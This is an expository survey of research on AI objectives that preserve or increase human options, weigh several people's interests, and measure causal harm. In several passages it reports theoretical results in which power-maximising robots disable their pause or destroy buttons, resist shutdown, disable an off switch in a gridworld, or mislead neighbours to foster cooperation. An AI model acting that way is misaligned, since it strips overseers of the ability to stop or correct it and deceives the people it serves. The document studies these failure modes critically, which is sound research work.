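In the widest version of the problem, people lose most of their say over their societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many harmless-looking uses of AI could together cause this, even if no AI system ever seeks power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. That dependence weakens each time AI replaces people in one of these roles. For example, a state that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as do some governments that rely on oil revenue.

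Each step can make sense to the people who take it. A company that replaces its staff saves money, and its competitors have to follow or lose business. The changes can also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them. A penalty on each deployment would miss almost all of this because, as with the water tank, the outcome would be nearly the same without any one company, and another would probably take its place.

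One objection is that AI systems that faithfully serve their users would help people see the danger and organise against it. The energy simulation partly supports this, since self-interested households preserved the reserve when they were patient enough. But foresight may not suffice when those who hold back lose to those who don't, as happened in Willis and colleagues' large groups.

Critics can also point out that people have influence for reasons other than their work. Pensioners vote and own shares, and voting rights expanded in rich countries while machines took over most farm labour. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that displaced farm workers found jobs that machines couldn't do, and that laws protecting votes and property depend on institutions that might stop needing people.

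It is also unclear what would count as a loss of human influence. If AI makes everyone richer, people could control a smaller share of the economy, and so have less power relative to AI systems, yet still have more options than before. The argument rests on historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives, and none of the simulations above models a government or a labour market. The simulations show that small effects can add up to serious harm when nobody manages the total, but not how likely human influence is to erode this way.

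## Arguments for preserving people's options and for increasing them

An AI system that protects people's future options can aim either to avoid reducing them or to increase them. A capped reward serves the first aim by counting a person's options only up to the level they started from, as in the losses-only version of the reward in *Be Considerate*. An uncapped reward serves the second because it also counts increases above that level.

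Suppose a person can reach four rooms, which is 2 bits of options. A robot can stack boxes in a doorway, which saves it a step but leaves the person two rooms. It can also do nothing, or spend a step unlocking a door, which lets the person reach eight rooms. Each step is worth 1 to the robot, and each bit has a weight of 2.

| Robot's action | Task reward | Person's options | Uncapped total | Capped total |
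|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the doorway | 1 | 1 bit | 3 | 3 |
| Leaves everything alone | 0 | 2 bits | 4 | 4 |
| Unlocks the door | −1 | 3 bits | 5 | 3 |

Neither robot blocks the doorway, but they act differently if the person starts out locked in a single room, with 0 bits, and unlocking the door would give them four rooms. The uncapped total is 3 for unlocking the door and 0 for leaving it locked, so the robot with the uncapped reward unlocks it. The capped total is −1 for unlocking the door and 0 for leaving it locked, so the robot with the capped reward leaves the person trapped. Raising the weight makes no difference, because the capped term is zero either way.

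### The case for increasing options

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, wanted robots to help in cases like this. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey people, and the Third to protect itself, unless an earlier law conflicts. Robots can't reliably apply a word like "harm", and even lawyers argue about what it covers. Salge and Polani therefore propose a quantity that a robot could calculate in place of each law:

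- **First Law:** the person's empowerment.
- **Second Law:** how much the person's actions can influence what the robot perceives. This gives the robot a reason to stay within the person's reach and to react to them predictably.
- **Third Law:** the robot's own empowerment, which falls to zero if it breaks down.

In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam that is harmless to the robot blocks a person's path. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person, in the way. The robot doesn't need to be told what a laser is or where the person wants to go. But it has a reason to block the beam only when the person is close enough to pass it within the few steps the calculation covers. A longer horizon would take much more computation. They acknowledge that a short one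 misses cases where a restriction now prevents damage later, as environmental laws do.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which offers a moral argument for increasing people's options. On this approach, how well off people are depends on what they are able to do and be, as well as on what they actually achieve. Sen compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go hungry, but only the fasting person could eat. An AI system that only preserved each person's existing options would leave the starving person without food.

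Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, such as bodily health and control over one's environment, and argues that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of each. Sen declined to fix a list. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) builds on Sen's work and avoids a list by treating any condition of the world that a person might want to bring about as a possible goal. Its robot tries to increase people's power to attain such goals without knowing which ones they have.

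### The case for only preserving them

People often choose to limit their own options. If someone asks a friend to hide their car keys before a party, a robot that maximises options has a reason to give the keys back. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to consider later losses of options too, so it would offer people the means to harm themselves only if it thought they probably wouldn't harm themselves. The robot would then withhold the keys, but because of its own prediction about the person, which is a form of paternalism. A robot that only preserves options can leave the keys where the friend put them.

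More options can also make it harder to choose well. Heitzig and Potham show that their measure limits this problem. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other particular option on a menu. With their recommended setting, the robot maximises

number of options × (probability of picking the intended option)²

This comes to about 4.8 with 10 options, 5.3 with 19 and 2.8 with 100, so the robot offers 19. A robot maximising ordinary empowerment would offer the longest possible menu. But even with 19 options, the person gets what they wanted only 53% of the time, so the menu is not well designed. Someone has to choose the exponent, and a higher one would make the menu shorter.

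Their robot also has a reason to check orders before it does anything irreversible. In one example, people give the wrong order 10% of the time and a short delay matters little, so the robot does best by asking for confirmation once. This is a good reply to the worry about unrequested help if the robot's model of people's mistakes is accurate.

Dependence on the helper is a more serious objection. Salge and Polani suggest that a robot that looked far enough ahead would protect itself without any separate rule, because it would need to keep working to help people. Heitzig and Potham analyse a model in which a person can do more with the robot's help than without it, and the robot can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to use either button or would lose too much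 power while it was paused. So the more people rely on the robot, the stronger its reason to keep them from stopping it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it might one day start to act at random or even against people's power, which would give it a reason to make sure people can manage without it.

A cap doesn't automatically solve this problem. If the baseline is a world where the robot is already helping, switching it off reduces people's options, so a robot that preserves options has a reason to resist shutdown. To avoid this, the baseline would have to be what people could do without the robot.

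An uncapped reward also gives the robot an incentive to keep changing the world, however well off people already are. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot whose research is meant to help people but yields discoveries only it can understand, so its own power grows faster than theirs. The robot might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if false expectations helped them cooperate. And an assistant that increases one person's options can reduce another's, as Yang and colleagues found in their gridworlds. Because some actions will score well only through errors in the measure, Heitzig and Potham would have the robot favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, which weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

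They also consider using their measure as a constraint, so that people's power must never fall below its starting level. This constraint may be impossible to satisfy. If a flood is about to cut off a village, there may be no action that keeps the villagers' options where they were. A capped reward still works here because it lets the robot choose the smallest loss.

Defenders of the cap can answer the example of the trapped person by treating a rescue as a task. If a user orders the robot to open the door, the task reward covers the rescue, and the cap only keeps the robot from doing damage on the way. This works less well for bystanders, who may have no way to give the robot orders. A designer could instead set the cap at the starting level or at a minimum, an idea borrowed from Nussbaum, whichever is higher. With a minimum of 2 bits, the robot would free the trapped person but would not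 unlock an extra door for someone who could already reach four rooms. The designer would still have to decide how much is enough, and a number of bits is a poor guide.

### Non-obstruction

Alex Turner, who co-wrote the work on attainable utility preservation, proposed a test called non-obstruction in 2020. An AI system passes if switching it on leaves people no worse off for any of a range of goals they might have. For every goal g in the range, the condition is

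V_g(AI on) ≥ V_g(AI off)

where V_g is how well a person would do if g were their goal and they pursued it, given how the AI behaves.

Suppose someone has a spare room that could become a workshop, a study or a nursery. The table gives an invented score for how well each project would turn out if they wanted it.

| | Workshop | Study | Nursery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Robot builds a workshop immediately | 10 | 2 | 2 |
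| Robot clears the room and waits for instructions | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Robot installs large desks | 9 | 9 | 5.9 |

The robot that builds a workshop fails, even if the person wants one, because it would have built the same thing for someone who wanted a nursery. The robot that waits passes because the person's goal determines what happens to the room. Turner used this reasoning to explain the value of corrigibility, meaning that an AI system lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them. Designers can't be sure of giving an AI the right goal, but an AI that people can redirect can be useful for many goals.

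The robot that installs desks also fails the non-obstruction test because it causes a tiny loss on one goal, although it greatly improves the other two. Allowing a loss of up to 2% would let it pass. A robot that did nothing would also pass, as would one that left a trapped person trapped. Non-obstruction is therefore a minimum standard, and an AI system that meets it could go on to increase people's options.

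The result also depends on what would happen without the robot. If a burst pipe would have ruined the room, even the robot that builds an unwanted workshop might pass. V_g depends on how competent people are, too. If the designer assumes that people never make mistakes, a robot could leave the room full of half-finished wiring and still pass, since a flawless electrician could complete it safely. Turner offered non-obstruction as a way to think about AI behaviour and did not expect a robot to calculate it.

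The same test can cover bystanders if it includes their goals. The robot that clears the room would then fail if it left the boxes in a neighbour's parking space. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyse non-obstruction and define a related condition, shutdown instructability, which concerns how an AI responds to shutdown instructions. They show that under this condition people keep their autonomy and the AI avoids harming its user, but bystanders would need separate protection.

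### Losing options with people's approval

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that the simpler approach of building AI systems that do what people intend, and relying on people to object if they start to lose options, would fail even if the AI understood people perfectly and never lied. Like a recommender that aims for clicks, an AI that aims for approval may get it more easily by simplifying people's wants than by satisfying them. People may not object, because they can feel in control when they aren't.

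Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated person who repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally good in the long run. The value the person places on each option drifts at random. Over 10,000 choices without an AI, the person chooses all four about equally often. They then add an AI that recommends whichever option it expects the person to value most, and each recommendation slightly raises the value of that option. This increase is only 1/200 the size of the random drift, but the person ends up choosing a single option almost all the time. The effect is weaker but still occurs when the AI knows only the person's original values.

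Small nudges can have such a large effect because random changes partly cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. After 10,000 random steps of size 1, a value is typically about 100 away from where it started. The same number of nudges of size 1/200 in one direction moves it by 50. The result therefore assumes that nothing, such as boredom or advice from friends, pulls the person's values back.

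The other three options remain available throughout the simulation, but the person has stopped wanting them, which is an induced preference shift. A measure of what the person could do would show no loss, so neither a capped nor an uncapped reward for options would necessarily prevent this shift. Mitelut and colleagues preserved the variety of choices by limiting how far the AI could lower an option's value, but this limit protects preferences directly.

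Their proposed objective adds a separate term for agency, which they define as the total value of the goals open to a person. It counts gains in full and multiplies the value of any goal that has become less attainable by a penalty factor. They introduce this factor to stop a large gain on one goal from justifying the complete loss of another, but the formula as written doesn't do this. Suppose two goals are worth 5 each, and an action raises one to 12 and reduces the other to 0. The total rises from 10 to 12 + (factor × 0) = 12, whatever the factor is. Applying the factor to the amount lost would fix this. With a factor of 2, the loss of 5 would count as 10 and outweigh the gain of 7, so the AI would reject the action.

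One objection is that an AI that really understood people's intentions would know that they want to stay in control. Mitelut and colleagues would accept this if designers made long-term agency part of the AI's task, but they don't think that will happen by default. They also concede that no AI could calculate its effects on everyone's future goals, so they suggest checking its actions against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. That would protect the most important options without requiring the AI to maximise the rest.

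### How AI assistants treat their users' choices

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six behaviours that they consider supportive of human agency. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 500 test messages, and another marked the replies by deducting points from 10. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

| Desired behaviour | Situation in the test | Average score |
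|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid manipulating values | The user puts an unusual value ahead of, say, money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | The user's message contains a false statement | 39.6% |
| Leave important decisions to the user | The user asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | The user wants guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
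| Maintain social boundaries | The user proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The list includes behaviours that preserve people's options and behaviours that increase them. Respecting an unusual value preserves a choice the user has already made, while teaching the user something increases what they can do later. Models that did well on one behaviour often did badly on another. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's.

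Newer models had mixed results. Four of the latest models in the study scored between 62% and 81% for asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. But scores for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models to between 12% and 24% for its Claude 4 models. The study covers models released up to 2025, so it doesn't show how assistants behave in late 2026.

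Some of the scores also depend on a contested view of agency. When users asked the assistant to make a major decision for them, the typical assistant hesitated but then recommended something, and lost points for it. A stressed user who asks someone else to decide has arguably made a choice too, and an assistant that refuses takes away the option to delegate. Sturgeon and colleagues advise developers not to try to maximise the scores.

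They also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. The people often disagreed, and the marking model agreed with their average rating more closely than individual raters did. This supports the marking, but it doesn't show that users of high-scoring assistants have more control over their lives. Each test consists of a single message from a simulated user, so it can't detect the gradual narrowing that Mitelut and colleagues describe. The scores also cover only how an assistant treats the person it is talking to, not how its help affects anyone else.

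## Theory of weighing several people against each other

When an AI system affects several people, its designer has to decide how much one person may lose for another's benefit. Different people's rewards have no common scale, so adding them up can be misleading. Suppose a cleaning robot has to block one of two doorways. Ana, who uses the left one, loses 1 unit of reward for each step she has to wait, and Ben, who uses the right one, loses 100. A robot that minimises the total loss will keep Ana waiting for up to 99 steps to save Ben one step. This is reasonable if waiting really is a hundred times worse for Ben, perhaps because he is in severe pain. But the robot will do the same if both mind waiting equally and someone recorded Ben's rewards in larger numbers.

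Watching Ben doesn't settle the question, because multiplying all his rewards by 100 leaves his best plan unchanged. If he plans well, he will behave the same way in both cases. Asking him may not help either, since he has a reason to exaggerate. A caring coefficient of 1/100 for Ben would put him level with Ana, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that appropriate values may be difficult to find.

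A designer could instead set each person's scale so that their worst possible outcome is 0 and their best is 1. Dhillon and Mertens defended a rule of this kind in 1999. But it gives the same range to someone whom the robot can at worst annoy and someone whose leg it can break. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that three rules are all sums that differ only in the unit of comparison: this one, John Harsanyi's weighted sum, and a rule from Kaneko and Nakamura that multiplies people's gains. A designer who adopts any of them has chosen a unit, even if they don't realize it.

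The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a rule based only on how people rank three or more options, with no comparison of their wellbeing, can't satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless it always follows one person's ranking. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around this result is to use richer information about how well off people are. But Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even rules that compare both levels and differences of wellbeing can't account for some questions of distribution.

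### Three rules and one noisy corridor

Suppose the robot must clean a corridor in the morning, at noon or in the evening, and the noise disturbs three residents differently. The table gives invented scores for how well each resident's day would go.

| Cleaning time | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 90 |
| Noon | 8 | 5 | 3 | 16 | 3 | 120 |
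| Evening | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 64 |

A robot that maximises the sum cleans in the morning, one that puts the worst-off person first cleans in the evening, and one that maximises the product cleans at noon.

The rules also need different information. Multiplying all of Cleo's scores by 10 makes the sum favour evening and the worst-off rule favour morning, but the product still favours noon. If 10 is instead added to each of Cleo's scores, the sum still favours morning, and the other two rules switch to it. The sum therefore needs a common unit but no common zero. The worst-off rule needs levels that can be compared directly between people. The product needs a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit.

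*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies weighted sums with a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences between risky prospects, and the robot's, follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the robot is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone affected is. Under these assumptions, the robot must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights, so it gives no reason to set Ben's at 1 rather than 1/100. An equally weighted sum also gives no reason to give people a fair chance. If Ana and Ben want the last seat on a shuttle equally, handing it to Ana scores the same as tossing a coin.

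Under the worst-off rule, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, only the lowest score counts. If Ana, Ben and Cleo each start with their evening score of 4, the rule would forbid a change that raised Ana's and Ben's scores to 100 but lowered Cleo's to 3.9.

The product avoids both extremes, but it is awkward for side effects. If a score of zero means someone is as well off as they would have been without the robot, anyone harmed scores below zero, and two negative scores multiply to a positive number. A designer can avoid this by adding a large enough constant to everyone's score, but this brings the rule closer to a sum. With 10 added to every score in the table, the product favours morning too.

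In 2024, Alamdari and colleagues proposed considerateness as a route to pluralistic alignment, meaning AI behaviour that respects people's diverse values. They argue that an AI agent should pursue its own goals in a way that contributes to collective welfare and protects people's ability to pursue theirs, but that it doesn't have to conform to other people's preferences or to social norms. They suggest giving more weight to whoever is worse off, a compromise that economists call a generalized Gini rule. In the corridor example, weighting the lowest score by 4 and the others by 1 gives 23 for morning, 25 for noon and 24 for evening.

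They also suggest that members of a group could vote on a common value function, which the agent would weigh against those of other groups. Voting can avoid comparing scales within a group, but the agent still has to compare the groups. Someone also has to decide who belongs to each group, and if a group of ten has the same weight as a group of a thousand, each of its members has far more influence. The proposal therefore adds ways to represent disagreement but leaves the choice of rule open.

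### Fairness over time

A robot that maximises the sum separately each day will clean every morning and always disturb Cleo. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) argues that fairness often depends on the whole history of decisions. It compares two plans for delivering 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. In the first, country A gets 20,000 a month for two months, then country B gets the same. In the second, each country gets 10,000 a month. Both plans give each country 40,000, but the first leaves B with nothing for the first two months.

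Long-term fairness depends only on the final result, so the two plans are equally fair by this measure. Periodic fairness is measured at regular intervals, anytime fairness at every step, and bounded fairness whenever some condition holds, such as the delivery of another million doses. Suppose a monthly check records the running total of whichever country has less. The four results add up to 0 + 0 + 20,000 + 40,000 = 60,000 for the first plan and 100,000 for the second.

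To plan for any of these, an agent needs a record of who has received what. Alamdari and colleagues tested this with a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut per step for five customers. Customers are not always at the counter, and a doughnut for an absent customer is wasted. The server's reward was the logarithm of the product of the customers' doughnut totals, with 1 added to each total so that a customer with no doughnuts didn't make the product zero.

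The FairQCM method learns more from each step by also calculating what the reward would have been with different past totals. For example, if Ana gets a doughnut when she and Ben have three each, FairQCM can also calculate the reward for giving her that doughnut if she had five and Ben had one. FairQCM scored higher than methods that stored the same totals without the extra calculation, and higher than a neural network that had to learn what to remember. It also did best in a simulation of a bank that had to give two groups equal numbers of loans while making a 10% profit.

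The doughnut episodes lasted only 100 steps. But running totals grow without limit, so an agent that works for years has more and more situations to learn about. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) multiply the old total by a number below 1 before adding each new reward. With a factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the total can't exceed 10.

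This also changes how the agent treats newcomers. Suppose Alice has received 1 unit per step for ten steps when Bob joins. An agent that remembers everything and always serves whoever has less gives Bob the next ten units. With a factor of 0.9, Alice's remembered total is about 6.5 and keeps shrinking, so Bob overtakes her after receiving five units. Kumar and Yeoh argue that making Alice wait the full ten steps could be unfair, because nobody else was there when she received her share. They also cite evidence that people forgive old wrongs more readily than recent ones. But under the same formula, what the robot owes a bystander for harm would also shrink over time, even if the harm was serious and nobody had made up for it.

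### Comparing people's power

Another approach compares people's ability to attain goals instead of their rewards. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a measure of this kind, and Heitzig and Potham derived most of it from axioms in 2026. The measure starts with goal-attainment capability, C, which is 1 if a goal already holds and otherwise is the discounted probability that the person will attain it. The robot calculates C for every goal on a list, using a model of how the person would act if they had that goal, including the mistakes they would make. Because C always lies between 0 and 1, nobody can dominate the total by having enormous rewards.

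A person's individual power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C²

where the sum runs over the possible goals. As with empowerment, a certain choice among four separate goals is worth 2 bits. The square favours reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, is worth log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0.

The robot then combines everyone's power into

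P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ, the Greek letter xi, sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality. The axioms lead to this formula in stages:

- **A sum over people:** P depends only on individual powers, treats people anonymously and rises with each person's power. When the robot compares two situations, anyone whose power is the same in both makes no difference. P must then be a sum of some function f of each person's power, possibly transformed afterwards.
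- **A focus on the powerless:** Adding an all-powerful person must leave P unchanged, so f must approach 0 as power grows.
- **Indifference to common delays:** Delaying everyone's goals equally must not reverse any comparison. Such a delay subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, so f must be linear or exponential.
- **Aversion to inequality:** Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their order, must raise P. Only f = −2^(−ξI), up to a constant factor, meets all these conditions.
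- **Addition for one person:** If one person faces two unrelated situations, the values of P must add up, which requires the logarithm outside the sum.

If ξ = 1 and two people have 2 bits each, P = −log₂ (¼ + ¼) = 1. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, P = −log₂ (⅛ + ½), or about 0.68. The bits add up to 4 in both cases, but the robot prefers the equal split because P is higher.

A higher ξ protects a person's last bit, the choice between two goals, more strongly. With ξ = 2, four people with 1 bit each give P = −log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person's term rises from ¼ to 1. The other three terms stay above zero however much power those three people gain, so P is negative.

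Heitzig and Potham prove that this protection holds against gains to k others who start at 1 bit if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. In 2025 they chose ξ = 1 to protect a person's last binary choice, but this guarantees protection only against gains to one other person. If taking away that choice raises two others from 1 bit to 3 each, the sum inside the logarithm falls from 1.5 to 1.25, so the robot would take it away. To rule this out when a million others gain, ξ would have to be about 20.

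A high value of ξ would make P behave almost like the worst-off rule. When ξ is near zero, P behaves like the product rule, applied to the effective number of goals each person can attain. The axioms therefore narrow the choice to a family of rules ranging from the product rule to the worst-off rule, and a designer still has to pick one.

The common scale is also somewhat unreliable because it depends on the list of goals. If the list has a separate goal for each of a lamp's 256 colours, control of the lamp is worth 8 bits again. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others. They suggest counting every possible state of the world as a goal, but the result would then depend on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states.

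To plan ahead, the robot combines moments much as P combines people, so it prefers steady power to power that rises and falls. But it calculates P for each moment first, which discards the information about who had the power. Suppose Ana has 3 bits and Ben has 1 today. The result is the same whether they swap tomorrow or Ben stays behind, although swapping seems fairer. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that combines each person's power over time before comparing people. They chose to combine people first mainly for practical reasons, including easier planning.

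### How the robot would behave

Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to share resources equally in most cases and to follow social norms that help people attain their goals. Their more precise predictions come from small models with one person. In the earlier example of a robot that checks orders, each step of delay multiplies the value of a goal by 0.99. People then have a discounted chance of 0.891 of getting what they want if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice. (The 2025 paper predicted two confirmations for similar settings.)

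The robot also has a reason to make binding commitments. Someone who faces two unlabelled buttons can't use them to pursue a goal, but if the robot labels them and commits to doing what the labels say, the person can choose what happens. Heitzig and Potham prove that the robot does best by committing to what it would have done anyway, provided the person is perfectly rational and believes the commitment. A real person would also have to understand the commitment, which could be long and complicated.

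The theory also makes the less welcome predictions that the robot will usually disable its destroy button and may disable its pause button. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot then leaves its pause button working only if the person has less than about a 1 in 11 chance of pressing it at each opportunity, which makes the button a weak safeguard.

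Heitzig and Potham hypothesise, without a formal analysis, that the robot might also manipulate what people expect of one another. For example, it could tell each of two neighbours that the other had agreed to save water, if this would lead both to save water and have more options later. They suggest penalising the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's model predicts. They also say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when they raised its measure of human power. But that measure doesn't account for whether people were deceived, so a high score can't show that the deception was acceptable.

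The 2025 paper includes a gridworld test in which a locked door separates a person from their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing the person's goal. The test included only one person, so it provides no evidence about how the robot would weigh people against each other.

### Who belongs in the total

Adding a person to the total always lowers P unless that person is all-powerful. With ξ = 1, P is 2 for one person with 2 bits, 1 for two such people, and 0 for four, even though each person still has 2 bits. If the robot could influence how many people there are, it would have a reason to prevent births. If it left people who died out of the sum, it would also score a death as an improvement.

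A designer could keep the dead in the sum with 0 bits each, which would remove the reward for killing but not the reward for preventing births. Averaging over people would make population size irrelevant when everyone has the same power. But the average changes when an all-powerful person joins, so averaging would violate one of the axioms. Heitzig and Potham avoid the question in their formal model by assuming a fixed set of people, and they acknowledge that population ethics problems are likely to arise in very large settings.

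They also acknowledge that someone has to decide who counts as human. The formula doesn't determine this, because the list of people is one of its inputs. A robot whose list covered only a building's residents would have no reason to leave room for a visitor.

### Welfare floors

A designer can protect individuals without choosing a new rule by setting a floor below which nobody's welfare may fall. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider an AI model that repeatedly chooses between two options. They measure each person's welfare relative to what a model choosing at random would give them, then maximise a weighted sum of these measures subject to a floor for each person.

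They prove that the best solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum in which some people have extra weight. Only people whose welfare is exactly at their floor can get it. In the noisy corridor, a floor of 3 for Cleo rules out the morning and makes noon the best remaining choice. A weighted sum gives the same result if Cleo's weight is between 3 and 5 and the others' weights are 1. With a floor, the designer can state the protection directly instead of searching for the weight that produces it.

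Some floors also avoid the problem of scale. A designer can require that nobody do worse than under random choice, or that nobody lose more than a set fraction of the most the model could have done for them. Both floors compare only outcomes for the same person, so recording Ben's losses as 100 instead of 1 doesn't change whether his floor is met. The choice of scale still affects the weighted sum, which determines how to distribute everything above the floors.

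Requiring that bystanders do at least as well as they would under random choice protects them only weakly, since they might have been much better off had the AI done nothing. But a model that chooses at random always meets this standard, so a solution always exists. Stricter standards can be impossible to meet for everyone at once, for example if every route a robot could take would harm somebody. The theorem applies only when some solution meets the standard for everyone.

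Wojtowicz and colleagues used 2,387 people's preferences about chatbot responses to test floors, which set a minimum level of welfare for each person. When they maximised the plain sum of everyone's welfare, some people ended up worse off than under random choice. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare fell further as the floors rose. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people. The results assume that a weighted list of 15 features can describe each person's preferences, so a floor guarantees nothing about what those features leave out.

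Ordinary chatbot training already weighs people against each other. Under the same assumptions, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that training on pooled ratings has the same average effect on welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. The weights therefore depend on who the raters are, and people outside the pool get no weight. Explicit weights and floors would make such choices easier to dispute, but they would give power to whoever sets them, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who that should be.

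## Theory of separating the AI's effects from other actors' effects

Every rule for weighing people's losses assumes that the designer can tell which losses the AI caused. If an agent is penalized for every change, whoever makes it, it has a reason to stop other people from acting. In the sushi gridworld of Krakovna and colleagues, an agent with no impact penalty usually left the diner's dish alone, but a penalty for changes from the starting state led the agent to take the dish.

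Comparing with inaction fixed this case but didn't remove every reason to interfere. In another of their gridworlds, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. Under an inaction baseline, penalties that counted both lost and gained abilities prevented this, but penalties that counted only lost abilities did not.

The comparison is also hard to interpret when other people respond to the AI. Suppose a driver stops to wave a delivery robot across the road, and a second car hits the first. If the robot had stayed at its depot, nobody would have stopped, so the whole collision counts as the robot's effect, even though two drivers made choices in between. The comparison understates the robot's effect when someone else would have acted in its place. For example, a robot that blocks a wheelchair ramp counts as having no effect if another robot would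 have blocked it a moment later. When agents cause a harm together, as with the two robots in the corridor, the whole harm counts as each agent's effect.

When real people change their behaviour in response to an assistant, someone has to decide whether to attribute the change to the assistant or to the people themselves. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the user's and the bystander's policies fixed.

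### Counterfactual harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares what happened to a person with what would otherwise have happened to that same person, instead of comparing averages. It describes two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, but some of those who die after the second treatment would have lived without it.

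The harm that an action did, given its outcome, is

harm = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, and y\* is an outcome that might have followed from a default action, such as no treatment. U is how good an outcome is for the person, and P(y\*) is the probability of y\* given everything that actually happened. Because of the maximum, cases where the person would have been worse off under the default can't cancel cases where they would have been better off. Reversing the subtraction gives the benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the ordinary difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

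If survival is worth 1, the first treatment has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm. The second saves 80% of the half who would have died, a benefit of 0.4, and kills 20% of the half who would have lived, a harm of 0.1. The net gain is 0.3 in both cases, but an agent that subtracts any positive multiple of the harm from its reward will choose the first.

Penalising counterfactual harm also keeps an agent from treating losses with other causes as its own. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the trade, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment. Its objective doesn't distinguish the market's swings from its own effects, the same flaw as the sushi robot's. An assistant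 that penalises counterfactual harm never lowers her expected return.

Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment, even if the agent retrains there. To avoid this, the agent needs a causal model, which data alone may not supply. For example, clinical trials of two treatments could each show 80% survival, against 50% without treatment, and the harm from each treatment could still be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. A designer who doesn't know the causal model can still calculate an upper limit on the harm.

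Someone also has to choose the default action. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, she hasn't harmed him, since nobody expected a gift. But if she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is to hand them over, and keeping them harms him.

### When someone else would have done it

Comparing what happened with what would have happened without the AI's action fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome, which philosophers call preemption. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that fails to distinguish a refugee camp from a nearby rebel camp and bombs the refugee camp. The rebels were about to kill all the refugees, who would therefore have died either way, so the bombing counts as harmless under this comparison.

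Beckers and colleagues' definition of harm has two conditions. The outcome must be worse for the person than a default level of wellbeing, and the event, rather than an alternative, must have caused that outcome rather than a better one. They test for causation by changing the event while holding selected facts as they actually were. In the drone case, the rebels did not kill the refugees. If that fact is held fixed and the drone drops no bomb, the refugees live, so by this definition the drone harmed them.

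Richens and colleagues reach similar verdicts by cutting causal paths. In one example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. They cut the path from Alice's theft to Eve's decision, so that Eve still doesn't steal the clubs in the imagined world where Alice leaves them alone. Bob keeps his clubs there, so Alice's theft counts as harm.

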